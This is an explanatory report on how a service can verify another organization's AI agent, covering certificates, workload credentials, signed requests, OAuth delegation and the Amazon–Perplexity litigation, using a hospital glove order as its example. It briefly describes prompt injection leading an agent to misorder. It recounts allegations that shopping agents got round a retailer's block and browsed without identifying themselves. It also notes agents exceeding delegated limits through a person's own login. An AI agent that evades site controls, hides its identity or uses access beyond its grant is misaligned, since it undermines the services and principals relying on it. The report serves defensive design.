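# Verifying another organization's AI agent: its operator, model, configuration and delegated authority

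## What must a service check when another organization's agent makes a request?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to work through a task in several steps. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the agent plans, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and starts again. Companies use agents to process documents, answer customers and write code. Some agents now send requests to services at other organizations, and those services have to decide what to believe about the sender.

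In the example used throughout, hospital A's purchasing agent orders gloves from supplier B. The hospital allows the agent to spend up to 5,000 euros, and this permission expires on Friday. Supplier B receives only a network message, which anyone could have written. Supplier B is the relying party, the service that receives the request and decides whether to honour it, and it must answer five questions.

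- Who operates the agent? The operator is the organization that runs the agent and answers for it, here hospital A.
- Which model does it run? Some models are easier to manipulate than others, so a cautious supplier might want a human to review orders from the weaker ones.
- With which configuration? This covers whatever shapes a deployed agent besides its model: instructions, tools, safeguards and settings.
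- For which principal does it act? The principal is the person or organization on whose behalf the agent acts. Here that is hospital A again. If a procurement firm ran the agent for the hospital, the firm would be the operator and the hospital the principal.
- With what permission? Gloves, up to 5,000 euros, until Friday.

Security engineers distinguish authentication (who is this?) from authorization (may it do this?). Supplier B can be certain that a message comes from hospital A and still have no reason to think that anyone there approved the purchase. The message might come from the hospital's catering agent, which isn't authorized to buy gloves.

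### Keys, signatures, certificates and tokens

Most of the evidence a relying party can check depends on public-key cryptography. Hospital A generates two linked numbers, a private key *sk* that it keeps secret and a public key *pk* that it gives out. To sign an order *m*, the hospital computes a signature *s* = Sign(*sk*, *m*). Supplier B then computes Verify(*pk*, *m*, *s*), which returns true only if the signature matches both the order and the public key. If someone changes 50 boxes to 500 in transit, the check fails. Without the private key, nobody can feasibly produce a signature that passes.

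A valid signature proves only that whoever signed these exact bytes could use the private key. It doesn't show whose key it is or whether it has been stolen.

A hash function turns data of any length, even hundreds of gigabytes of model weights, into a short string of fixed length, such as 256 bits. The same input always gives the same string, and nobody can feasibly find two different inputs that share one. A checker can therefore tell whether code, weights or settings have changed by comparing their string with the expected one.

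A certificate is a signed statement, usually from a company or agency called a certificate authority, that a public key belongs to a named holder for a stated period. To check it, supplier B needs the authority's public key and must already have decided to trust it. Every chain of checks ends in a key like this, called a trust anchor, which has to be trusted on grounds other than cryptography.

A token carries a permission, often as signed data with an expiry date. The most common kind, a bearer token, works for whoever holds it. Other tokens are tied to a public key, and the presenter must sign something fresh with the matching private key. This check, called proof of possession, makes a copied token useless without the private key. Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo write in *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that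 bearer tokens and static API keys (long-lived passwords for programs) do not prove identity and that organizations often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. Certificates and tokens are both credentials, meaning signed data that a relying party can check.

### From IDs to delegated authority

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) was an early proposal to apply these tools to AI systems. It compares an AI system's ID to an aircraft's tail number, which identifies one particular plane and can be used to look up its maintenance history. The paper proposes assigning IDs to instances, where an instance is roughly one user's chat session with one system. An ID for the whole model would be too coarse, because two sessions with the same model can behave differently after different instructions, a malfunction or a hijacking. Each ID consists of a unique identifier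 and a set of attributes, such as safety certifications, the name of the deploying company or a link to past incidents.

They argue that existing labels fall short of this. An API token usually identifies a user or a device and means nothing to a different service. A line in the request naming the system is worse, since any attacker can copy it.

Chan and colleagues set four conditions for relying on an ID. First, the ID must arrive as its author created it. An attacker can alter an ID in transit, which an encrypted connection prevents. Second, the claimed author must be the real author. An attacker can invent an ID and attribute it to someone else, which a digital signature exposes. Third, the ID must belong to the instance that presents it. An attacker can attach a genuine ID to a different agent, so they suggest binding the ID to the agent's output, as existing content provenance standards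 do for other data. Fourth, the recipient must trust the author.

The fourth condition has no comparable remedy. Suppose hospital A signs an ID that names a well-tested model but runs a cheaper one. Supplier B then believes something false, even though the connection is secure, the signature is valid and the ID belongs to the agent. Chan and colleagues call their conditions necessary but not sufficient, and they recommend only limited experiments in which agents without IDs keep their access to services. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) still lists basic research questions as open: where services should require IDs, what an ID should include, when it should be traceable to the user, and how to avoid the known weaknesses of certificate authorities.

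An ID can show what an agent is without proving that anyone gave it a budget. In 2025, Tobin South and colleagues addressed this gap with a framework that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab presents as one for "authenticated, authorized, and auditable delegation of authority to AI agents". In the gloves example, the framework lets supplier B see who delegated the authority and what it covers, and lets an auditor trace the grant afterwards.

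### Four kinds of identity

"Agent identity" has several meanings. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) distinguish four of them in *AI Identity*, a review of about 80 sources, arguing that confusing them leads to solutions that do not fit the problem.

| Kind | What it picks out | Typical artifact | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Trained weights, architecture and provenance | Model card (the developer's description), hash of the weights | Until retraining |
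| Agent | A configured deployment: system prompt (standing instructions), persona, tools | Agent card, hash of the system prompt | A session or task |
| Workload | One running process or container | Short-lived certificate or token from a system such as SPIFFE, a framework for identifying running software | Briefly |
| Delegated | Authority that comes from a person or organization | OAuth access token (OAuth is the web's usual system for granting limited access), signed capability document | As long as the grant |

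In the terms used here, their "agent" level is the configuration.

Even if supplier B knew for certain which weights produced the order, it could not rule out fraud, because a fraudster can run the same weights. Two deployments of one model also have the same model-level identity, however differently they behave. The model card would not help either, because nothing cryptographically links it to the running software.

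Knowing the configuration would give the supplier a better idea of how the agent is likely to act. But the configuration includes instructions written as text, which is easy to copy and change. Otsuka and colleagues place most identity-related vulnerabilities at the configuration level, where an attacker can insert new instructions, steal credentials or abuse a tool without changing the model.

A workload credential could show that a particular process on hospital A's servers sent the order. In their phrase, it "authenticates the container and not the content". Thousands of processes may run the same configuration at once, and the credential distinguishes them but doesn't guarantee what any of them will do next. A delegated grant can specify the 5,000 euros and the Friday deadline precisely, yet contain nothing about the software that will spend the money.

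This scheme has no separate row for the operator. A workload credential points to the operator indirectly, through the organization that issued it, while a grant points to whoever gave the permission. In the glove order, both lead to hospital A. If the hospital ordered through a procurement firm, the credential would lead to the firm and the grant to the hospital, and supplier B would need to know which to call about an unpaid invoice.

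A credential that establishes an agent's operator, model, configuration and delegated authority still cannot guarantee what the agent will do. As Otsuka and colleagues point out, the same model can give different outputs for the same input.

### What changes at the company boundary

These questions are fairly easy to answer inside hospital A, where one login system identifies every agent, one set of rules applies to all of them, and one administrator can switch any of them off. Reid and colleagues call this singular governance, the first of three tiers. The second is federated governance, where several organizations work in a shared environment under agreed rules, such as a purchasing platform that both the hospital and the supplier had joined. The third is the open environment, which has no central authority. They warn that governance that suffices in the first tier does not suffice in the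 others, because the necessary controls are no longer within the deploying organization's reach.

*Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how crossing an organizational boundary affects delegation. Reece writes that, in the general case, the two organizations share no identity provider or policy store and have no agreement about the interaction. Supplier B has to judge authority that rests on hospital A's trust anchor, possibly without having dealt with hospital A before.

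The supplier could ask hospital A's server about each request, but Reece gives three reasons not to require this. Each check takes time, and agents may make requests very often. If the hospital's server is down, the supplier cannot sell. The organization that granted the authority also learns when and where its agent is using it, every time it does.

Hospital A can publish its public key through infrastructure open to everyone, but it is harder for supplier B to know that the key belongs to the real hospital. Some initial act has to tie the key to the institution, and Reece holds that no mechanism removes this step. Supplier B doesn't have to repeat it, though, because it can store the key after the first contact. When the hospital replaces the key, B can trust the new one if a signature links it to the old one.

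### Reece's ten requirements

From these difficulties Reece derives ten requirements for any solution. The right-hand column applies them to the gloves.

| Requirement | For the glove order |
|---|---|
| R1. Each handover of authority can only narrow it, and the relying party can check this from what it receives | If the purchasing agent passes the job to a second agent, that agent gets at most 5,000 euros |
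| R2. Verification works across organizations without an agreement specific to the interaction | Supplier B can check a grant from a hospital it has no contract with |
| R3. No call to the originating organization at the moment of decision | Supplier B decides from the request and from data it has already stored |
| R4. Proof of possession | A copied token is useless without the private key |
| R5. The principal's identity stays fixed along the chain | No intermediary can replace hospital A with hospital C |
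| R6. The agent's authority and the principal's entitlements must both allow the action | The agent may order gloves, and hospital A may buy on this account |
| R7. Withdrawal of authority is verifiable offline, with a limit on how old the information may be | Supplier B refuses if its list of withdrawn grants is too old |
| R8. Each party keeps tamper-evident records that fit together | Both sides can reconstruct the order in a dispute |
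| R9. The scheme works with existing formats and protocols | Neither side needs a single new transport |
| R10. Designated actions need a human decision at the time of execution, tied to the exact action and good for one use | A manager approves this order, and the approval cannot cover a second one |

R8 and R9 are recommendations ("SHOULD"), while the other eight contain firm obligations ("MUST"). R6 addresses the confused deputy, a program led to use its own authority for someone who lacks that authority. For instance, an agent allowed to order on hospital accounts might charge hospital C for hospital A's gloves. Giving the agent all of its principal's rights would be a poor solution, because anyone who took over the agent would also gain those rights.

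R3 and R7 are in tension, as Reece acknowledges. If supplier B refreshes its list of withdrawn grants once a day, a permission that the hospital cancels on Wednesday morning may still work until Thursday. Refreshing the list more often shortens the delay but restores some of the dependence on the other organization that R3 was meant to avoid.

Two projects that have worked on R10, EMILIA Protocol and OASNT, report that they can tie a human approval to one exact action and accept it only once. R10 also requires the delegated authority itself to state that approval is needed, so that no intermediary can drop the requirement, and neither project fully meets this part. OASNT keeps the rule in the relying party's settings instead. Reece suspects that current credential formats are the limit, because two quite different designs fell short on the same clause. Reece also reports a personal implementation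 of all ten requirements but has not published its details.

None of this is a standard. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, lets anyone post a draft, and it lists Reece's as an individual submission with no publication stream. Version 02 is dated 31 August 2026 and expires on 4 March 2027. The list is useful as one author's careful statement of the problem, with comments from a few implementers.

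The requirements cover the acting workload, its authority and its principal, but not the agent's model or configuration, which are the subjects of two of supplier B's five questions. Reece also sets aside the misuse of valid authority, for example through prompt injection, where an agent follows instructions planted in material it reads.

The requirements also assume that the agent has no other route to the same resource, which may be their weakest assumption in practice. If the hospital's purchasing manager has also given the agent a personal password for supplier B's web shop, the agent can order through the shop, where the 5,000-euro limit in its token doesn't apply. In the NIST post, Fisher and Galluzzo describe giving agents personal and company credentials as a common pattern. According to figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite, only 21.9% of organizations treat agents as identities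 in their own right, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys.

### The scope of NIST's first project

Official US work on agent identity began with agents used inside an enterprise. In February 2026, NIST published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards apply to agents. The paper excludes the problem of "external agents from untrusted sources" from "this initial effort" and says later iterations could take up public-facing or individual agents.

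Strictly, the exclusion covers only untrusted sources, and a hospital with a long-standing supply contract might not count as one. But the three use cases, which are staff efficiency, security analysis and software deployment, all fall within one organization. Booth and colleagues say they chose these because an enterprise has more control over and visibility into its own agents and the systems they reach. Supplier B lacks that control and visibility over the hospital's agent.

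The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference session description that still refers to the demonstration project as planned. In November 2026 the project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, offered a summary of those comments and invited more on a rolling basis. (The NCCoE is NIST's cybersecurity centre, and "SI", for "super intelligence", is the page's term for AI.)

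## Which organization runs the agent?

Supplier B first wants to know who operates the agent. Certificates are the oldest way to find out, and the newer schemes for agents use most of the same parts.

### Checking a certificate

Suppose the purchasing agent connects to supplier B and presents a certificate with hospital A's name in it. B's software then makes six checks.

1. Does the certificate come from an issuer that B trusts? Anyone can make a certificate with the hospital's name in it, so the software looks at who issued this one. If the issuer holds a certificate from a higher authority, the software follows the chain upwards until it reaches a trust anchor on B's list. If it never reaches one, it rejects the certificate.
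2. Are the signatures valid? At each link, the software verifies the issuer's signature with the issuer's public key. The check fails if someone has swapped the name or the key.
3. Does the name match? A genuine certificate for hospital C passes the first two checks, so B compares the name with that of the customer whose account the order will charge.
4. Is the certificate in date? It contains a start and an end date.
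5. Has the issuer revoked it? An issuer can withdraw a certificate early, for example after a key theft. B consults a list that the issuer publishes or asks the issuer about this certificate. If no answer comes, B must either turn away a good customer or risk accepting a withdrawn certificate.
6. Does the caller hold the private key? Anyone who has received a certificate can send a copy, so B asks for proof of possession, here a signature over data that includes a random value B has just chosen.

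If all six succeed, B knows that the caller can use the key that the issuer linked to this name. How much B learns about the hospital depends on what the issuer checked before issuing the certificate. For most website certificates, the issuer checks only that the applicant controls the domain name, so a fraudster who has registered a similar domain would also pass.

### Workload identifiers and short-lived credentials

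One certificate for the whole hospital would not distinguish the purchasing agent from the catering agent. SPIFFE, short for Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, gives each running program, or workload, its own address, such as spiffe://hospital-a.example/purchasing. Here, hospital-a.example names the trust domain, the area in which one authority issues identities, and /purchasing names the workload. The IETF's working group on Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) is standardizing a more general format that includes SPIFFE addresses.

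The IETF draft *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to agents, which it treats as workloads that use a language model. It requires every agent to have exactly one WIMSE identifier and a credential that ties the identifier to a cryptographic key. Its six authors work at companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta.

When the purchasing agent starts, the hospital's identity server collects evidence about it, such as the machine it runs on, the software that launched it and perhaps a hardware attestation. If the evidence satisfies the hospital's rules, the server issues a short-lived credential. It repeats the process before the credential expires, and in SPIFFE each new credential comes with a new key. Kasselman and colleagues leave the choice of evidence to each deployment, so two hospitals could run very different checks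 and still issue credentials that look alike to supplier B.

Short-lived credentials are an alternative to revocation. If a credential lasts an hour, the hospital can stop renewing it, and supplier B doesn't have to check a list of withdrawn certificates. But the hospital's identity server has to be available all the time, because if it fails, the hospital's agents lose their credentials within the hour.

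SPIFFE's certificates require proof of possession, but SPIFFE also has a bearer token format, the JWT-SVID. A supplier that accepts a JWT-SVID skips the sixth check.

The draft also forbids giving the language model access to any credential. The program around the model keeps the key and signs the requests, so a planted instruction can't make the model reveal the key. Such an instruction could still lead the agent to order the wrong thing, and the program would sign that order.

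In this arrangement the hospital vouches for its own programs. Kasselman and colleagues describe SPIFFE as widely deployed and mature. Inside one company it needs little preparation because every service already trusts the same identity server. Supplier B, which is outside the hospital, must first obtain the public key of the hospital's identity server and decide to trust it.

### Mutual TLS and signed requests

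The agent still has to present its credential, and it can do this once per connection or once per request.

In TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections, normally only the server presents a certificate. In mutual TLS the client presents one too, and during connection setup each side proves that it holds the private key for its certificate. Supplier B can then attribute everything that arrives over the connection to the agent. Someone who records the traffic cannot reuse it on another connection.

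Many services, however, don't receive connections directly. A proxy or load balancer in front of supplier B's order system ends the agent's TLS connection and opens a new one to the order system, which therefore receives the proxy's identity instead of the agent's. The proxy can add a line stating which certificate it received, but the order system then has to trust the proxy and ensure that nobody else can add such a line.

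With signed HTTP requests, the agent puts the proof into the message itself. (HTTP is the format of web requests.) It signs selected parts of the order and attaches the signature, which the proxy forwards with everything else. In simplified form, a well-protected order has the signature

*s* = Sign(*sk*, method, host, path, H(body), expiry, nonce)

Here *sk* is the agent's private key, the method is the type of request, the host and path give its destination, and H(body) is a hash of the order. The nonce is a value the agent uses only once. If a proxy rewrites any signed part, even for harmless reasons, verification fails.

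If the signature doesn't cover H(body), the hash of the request body, a signature on an order for 50 boxes would also be valid for an order for 500. If it doesn't cover the host, it would also be valid for a request to another supplier that uses the same path. The WIMSE profile for signed requests requires the signature to cover the method, the path and a hash of the body, among other parts. Kasselman and colleagues point out that the profile's path component doesn't cover the host, so an agent has to sign the host separately.

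An exact copy of a fully signed order still passes verification, because nothing in it has changed. If supplier B accepts the copy, it ships the gloves twice. B can prevent this by storing each nonce until the signature expires and refusing any repeat. A short expiry time keeps the stored list small. Mutual TLS avoids this problem because its proof is valid for only one connection. According to the draft, many deployments use both methods.

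### Credentials for the public web

Workload credentials suit organizations that have already exchanged keys. For agents that approach services they have never dealt with, several public schemes now exist.

| Scheme | What it links | Who vouches for the link |
|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | A request and a web address that publishes keys | Whoever controls the address |
| Signed Agent Card | A description of an agent and a signing key | The card's publisher, usually the operator |
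| Registry or name service | An agent's name and its address, keys or description | The registry, as far as it checks its entries |
| Organization credential | A key and a registered legal entity | An issuer that has checked the entity |

Web Bot Auth has the best-documented use. Meunier and Major designed it to replace weaker ways of recognizing bots (*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, 2026). Websites commonly identify a bot by the name it sends, which is easy to copy, or by its internet address, which may belong to a cloud company that rents it to many customers. A shared secret would be stronger, but an agent would need a separate one for every site.

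Under this scheme, the agent's provider publishes its public keys at a web address. Each request carries that address and a signature. The website fetches the keys and verifies the signature. It can then log, limit or block requests carrying that address, as it would for a known bot. The provider and the website need no prior contact. The provider can also replace its keys without losing its reputation, because the website identifies it by the address.

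A valid signature shows that the request came from someone who holds a key published at that address. Meunier and Major write that it reveals "nothing about who operates the Agent", and it doesn't show that the agent is harmless or has permission to act. If the keys are at a reserved location on a domain, the domain's owner vouches for them. But an agent with a bad record can abandon its address and start again at another. The draft is meant for honest clients that want websites to recognize them, and it includes no safeguard against this.

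The scheme's minimum protection would be too weak for a glove order. An agent may sign only the host, and the signature is then valid for any request to that host until it expires. The draft recommends an expiry of no more than 24 hours. Meunier and Major leave the hash of the body optional because most automated traffic only fetches pages, and hashing would slow down programs that send large amounts of data. Supplier B should require orders to include the hash.

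*web-bot-auth* (Elimelech, 2026), a guide on a personal blog, reports that OpenAI signs its browsing agent's requests this way and that Google is experimenting with the method. It lists Cloudflare, Vercel and Amazon's web firewall among the services that verify the signatures. Akamai, which carries traffic for many websites, also verifies them and lets each customer decide whether to allow, challenge, delay or block the sender. So a small supplier can use the scheme without writing any code. Payment networks have built agent signatures on the same mechanism.

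These names don't show how many agents sign their requests. Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* puts non-human traffic at more than half of all internet traffic, but that figure includes both signed and unsigned programs. The specification is also still a draft. Its IETF working group adopted it on 1 September 2026 (IETF document history, 2026) and now develops it jointly.

Agent Cards are part of Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for messages between agents that Google introduced in 2025 and the Linux Foundation now hosts. A card is a file that lists an agent's name, provider, skills, web address and accepted login methods. The publisher can sign the card so that readers can detect later changes, but the protocol doesn't require a signature, and a signature doesn't prove that the description is true.

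Cards offer limited help with supplier B's problem because they mainly describe agents that receive tasks. The hospital's agent might read supplier B's card to learn how to place an order. If a caller refers supplier B to the hospital's card, B still needs proof that the caller is the agent the card describes, since anyone can refer to a public file. That proof must come from a login method, such as mutual TLS or a token. Companies' support for A2A is therefore weak evidence of how many of them verify callers.

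A registry collects such descriptions in one place. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal on consent and payment for agents' access to websites, cites a June 2026 draft by Meunier for a registry and an agent card to accompany Web Bot Auth. The card would let a provider state who it is, what its agent is for and how many requests to expect. The Agent Name Service, a separate 2025 proposal, borrows from the internet's domain name system. A service looks up an agent's name and gets back its address and certificate. Both are at an early stage. A registry that accepts every applicant would help supplier B find the hospital's agent but would give B no reason to trust it. A registry that investigates applicants would give B a reason, but it would also have the power to exclude agents.

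The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) comes closest to vouching for the organization itself. It oversees LEIs, the 20-character codes that identify companies in financial transactions. For the digital version, called a vLEI, an approved issuer checks the organization and its representatives, then gives the organization a credential tied to a key. Hospital A could use that key to sign its agent's key, which would connect an order to a registered legal entity. *Agents are going rogue, and it's up to the identity sector* (McConvey, 2026) names GLEIF among the bodies now building ways to verify agents. More than two million organizations have an LEI, but vLEIs are newer and much rarer, so few suppliers could demand one today.

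### The first-contact problem

A fraudster could register hospital-a-orders.example, obtain a certificate for it, publish keys there and sign an order for gloves. Supplier B would fetch the keys and verify the signature, and every check would succeed, because the checks only confirm that the order came from whoever controls that domain, in this case the fraudster rather than the hospital.

In Reece's terms, supplier B has completed acquisition, which software can do alone, but it has yet to complete binding, the initial act that ties a key to the real institution. An employee of B could do this by calling the hospital on a number from an official register and comparing keys. B and the hospital could also exchange keys when they sign a supply contract, or B could rely on an issuer that has already checked the hospital's registration. Relying on an issuer saves B work, but B then depends on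 how carefully the issuer checked.

How much effort B should put into this check depends on what it could lose. Reece similarly suggests matching reliance on public infrastructure to the consequences of the action. If the customer pays for the gloves in advance, B may accept control of a domain as sufficient evidence. If B ships 5,000 euros' worth on a 30-day invoice, it should want to know who will receive the bill.

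Reece warns that the keys B stores after first contact become a target, because an attacker who replaces one can impersonate the hospital. B needs to guard changes to its list of keys as carefully as changes to customers' bank details.

The two approaches also handle key replacement differently. With Web Bot Auth, supplier B recognizes a returning customer by its web address. If the hospital let its domain lapse and a stranger registered it, the stranger could publish new keys there and supplier B would take them for the hospital. Reece's approach relies on a signature from the old key, which the stranger couldn't produce. But a hospital that lost its old key would have to go through first contact again.

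### Software, instance or subagent?

Once supplier B has tied a key to hospital A, it still has to know which of the hospital's programs the credential identifies. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports on a joint session at IETF 127 in San Francisco in November 2026, where the WIMSE and OAuth standards groups discussed this problem. OAuth gives each client program an identifier, but its users haven't always been clear whether the identifier refers to a piece of software or to one running instance of it.

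Whether an identifier covers the software or a single running instance rarely matters for ordinary software, but it matters for agents because two copies can behave differently. Suppose one copy has picked up a planted instruction and starts ordering far too much. If its identifier covers the software, supplier B can block it only by blocking every copy. If the identifier covers the instance, B can block that copy alone, but each new instance starts without a history, so the hospital could escape a bad record by restarting the agent.

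The purchasing agent might create a subagent to compare glove sizes and place the order. If the subagent uses its parent's credential, supplier B can't tell the two apart. If it has its own credential with a new identifier, B needs something that connects that identifier to the parent and to the hospital. Kasselman and colleagues require one identifier per agent, which leaves open whether a subagent that exists for 30 seconds counts as an agent.

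Flanagan argues that what a service needs to identify depends on why it wants the identity. To determine who is responsible for a mistake, supplier B needs to know which organizations were involved and what authority they granted. To stop a malfunctioning copy, it needs to identify that instance. For some purposes it may not need to identify the agent, and collecting more identifying data makes it easier to track the people behind agents. Supplier B could reasonably ask for two identifiers, a stable one for the hospital and a short-lived one for the instance. It could have the hospital keep the records that connect each instance to its software and its parent.

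### Agents that present no credential

All of these methods require the agent to identify itself. An agent that works inside a person's browser can use that person's logged-in session. If hospital A's purchasing manager asks such an agent to buy gloves in supplier B's web shop, B receives the manager's usual cookies from the manager's usual computer.

Amazon and Perplexity, an AI search company, have been fighting over such an agent since 2025. Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon for a logged-in customer. *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), an analysis of the case by the law firm Cooley, describes how the assistant works. The assistant takes screenshots on the customer's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. The customer's computer makes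 all the requests to Amazon.

Amazon alleges in its complaint, which PPC Land quotes, that it set up a technical barrier to block the agent on 19 August 2025 and that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got around it. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, sent on 31 October, Amazon's lawyer, Kaba (2025), accused Perplexity of having "persistently refused to operate transparently". Amazon sued in November, accusing Perplexity of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for a customer, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity's AI Shopping Bots* (2026).

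On 9 March 2026 a district court temporarily barred the agent from the site, finding that Perplexity probably needed Amazon's permission even where customers had given theirs. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban on 4 August. Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, the judges concluded that the customer rather than Perplexity had "accessed" Amazon's computers, with the agent as a tool, because Perplexity's servers never communicated with Amazon's directly. They also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak.

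Cooley stresses that the ruling is narrow. The court assessed only Amazon's likelihood of success under the federal law and a similar California law, and it left contract claims open. The result could differ for an agent that has more autonomy or that contacts a website from its maker's own servers. An agent running in a cloud browser might therefore expose its maker to more legal risk than one running on the customer's laptop, even if both place the same order.

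On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court for a rehearing, according to FindLaw. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September. Amazon then changed its approach, filing an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). The courts have yet to decide whether Amazon can use its agreement with a customer to keep out that customer's agent.

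The day before that filing, Amazon began blocking Meta's assistant, Muse. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon cited concerns about security, privacy and transparency. Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said in its launch announcement that Muse can use passwords from secure storage without seeing them. According to Constantin, Meta declined Amazon's request to remove its store from Muse.

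The Muse block shows that a large retailer can sometimes recognize an undeclared agent, but if Amazon's account of August 2025 is right, its barrier against Comet lasted less than a day. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) presents a framework that combines several layers of evidence to attribute web agents, along with a test site for recording their behaviour. Such fingerprinting yields a guess about which agent is present, and even a correct guess wouldn't show supplier B whether the purchasing manager had asked for the gloves.

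*Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), by a partner at the consultancy Public Digital, advises services not to depend on detecting agents. It recommends checking the evidence provided by agents that declare themselves, and limiting consequential actions whether or not an agent declares itself. The safeguards include spending caps, a fresh confirmation from the person, a receipt and a way to undo the action. It also says that services should treat a valid session as evidence that someone controls the account, not as proof that a human clicked the button.

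This approach works even if the service can't tell an agent from a person, because a cap of 5,000 euros per week on the hospital's web shop account applies to both. In one of the remedies that Reece considers, a service could refuse requests in which an agent uses a person's own login, so that agents have to use their delegated authority. But the service would first have to tell the agent from the person, which it can't do reliably.

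The cap and confirmations also inconvenience human customers, since the manager faces them even when ordering without an agent. Supplier B can reduce this inconvenience by asking only about unusual orders, such as a large one to a new delivery address. Loosemore writes mainly about consumers and citizens but expects much of the advice to hold between businesses, where a supplier often has a known contact to ask. Supplier B has to ask the manager through a channel that the agent doesn't control, such as a phone call, because an agent in the manager's browser could click "confirm" itself.

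## How does an agent show that someone authorized it?

A certificate can show that the purchasing agent belongs to hospital A, but the hospital's catering agent may have an equally valid one. Supplier B also needs evidence that someone authorized the glove order. The usual way to provide it is OAuth 2.0, which lets a person give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. Apps use it, for example, when they ask for permission to read your calendar.

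Kasselman and colleagues build the authorization part of their July 2026 draft on OAuth, which involves four parties. The user is the hospital's purchasing manager, and the client is the agent. The authorization server checks who is asking and what the user approved, then issues access tokens. The resource server, here supplier B's order system, accepts the tokens. In the simplest case, supplier B also runs the authorization server, and the manager already has an account there.

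### From approval to token

1. The agent sends the manager's browser to the authorization server, along with the agent's identifier and the permission it wants.
2. The manager logs in and approves the request. Kasselman and colleagues recommend a login method that resists phishing, such as a passkey.
3. The server sends the browser back to the agent with a code.
4. The agent sends the code directly to the server and authenticates itself with its own credential, such as a workload certificate.
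5. The server issues an access token.
6. The agent sends its order with the token to supplier B's order system, which checks the token and decides.

The manager and the agent log in separately, and the agent never handles the manager's password. Someone who steals the code in step 3 can't use it without the agent's credential.

An agent installed on a laptop often cannot keep a credential of its own secret. For this case, OAuth adds a protection called PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange). The agent picks a random secret *v* and sends only its hash, *c* = H(*v*), in step 1. In step 4 it reveals *v*, and the server checks that H(*v*) equals *c*. A thief who intercepts the code may also have seen *c*, but cannot feasibly compute *v* from it.

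Sometimes an agent acts without a person taking part, such as when it restocks gloves overnight. The agent can then authenticate itself and request a token on its own behalf. That token shows that the authorization server lets the agent place orders, but not that a person approved a particular order.

### What the supplier can conclude from a token

Many access tokens are JSON Web Tokens (JWTs), which are signed pieces of text with named fields. The agent's token might contain the following:

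```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.supplier-b.example",
  "sub": "manager@hospital-a.example",
  "client_id": "spiffe://hospital-a.example/purchasing",
  "aud": "https://orders.supplier-b.example",
  "scope": "orders:create",
  "exp": 1796810400
}
```

| Field | Meaning | What supplier B can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| iss | Issuer | Which server's public key should verify the signature, and whether B trusts that server |
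| sub | Subject | The agent acts for the purchasing manager, whose account B has linked to hospital A |
| client_id | Client | The purchasing agent obtained the token, not the catering agent |
| aud | Audience | The token is meant for B's order system. B must refuse a token meant for another supplier |
| scope | Permission | The agent may create orders, but not cancel them or change the delivery address |
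| exp | Expiry, in seconds since 1970 | The token stops working at 10:00 UTC on Wednesday, 9 December 2026 |

The hospital's permission lasts until Friday, but this token expires on Wednesday. Short-lived tokens limit the damage from a leak, and the authorization server can keep issuing new ones until Friday.

The order system can check a JWT itself, using the issuer's public key. Other tokens are random strings it can't interpret, so it has to check each one with the authorization server. Kasselman and colleagues support both formats but prefer random strings when a token's fields would reveal too much about people.

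The token does not include gloves or 5,000 euros, so its scope, "orders:create", would also cover an order for 200,000 euros' worth of surgical robots. The subject field identifies the manager but does not show that the manager may spend the hospital's money. Supplier B has to know that from its own customer records.

### Impersonation and delegation

The token above names both the manager and the agent. If the agent instead logs in with the manager's password, the login identifies only the manager. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), an IETF standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, calls this difference delegation versus impersonation. In delegation, the agent keeps its own identity and openly represents the manager. In impersonation, the agent receives the manager's rights within some context and is indistinguishable from the manager there. A token can also allow impersonation if it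 names only the manager.

| The agent presents | What supplier B sees | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The manager's password or session | The manager | The agent can do everything the manager can, and B's logs do not separate the two |
| A shared API key | A valid key | Anyone who has the key can use it, and it often has no expiry date or named owner |
| A workload credential alone | The agent | It contains no evidence of who approved the order |
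| A delegated token | The manager and the agent | It limits the agent only as precisely as its scope |

Kalyanasundaram's *Identity and Access Management for AI Agents* reports that in most deployments an agent either inherits its user's session or uses a shared static secret. In their August 2026 post for NIST, Fisher and Galluzzo warn against both. When several people or programs share a credential, nobody can establish afterwards who acted. This matters most in fields such as payments and health data, where a party must not be able to deny a transaction. If the glove order turns out to be wrong, the manager can blame the agent, and supplier B has no record showing which of them placed it.

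They object to static keys for reasons besides theft. An API key typically gives access to a service's whole interface, and it may work for years even if the agent using it exists for only ten minutes. They also describe agents that run on an employee's computer under the employee's own account, which combines impersonation with very broad access.

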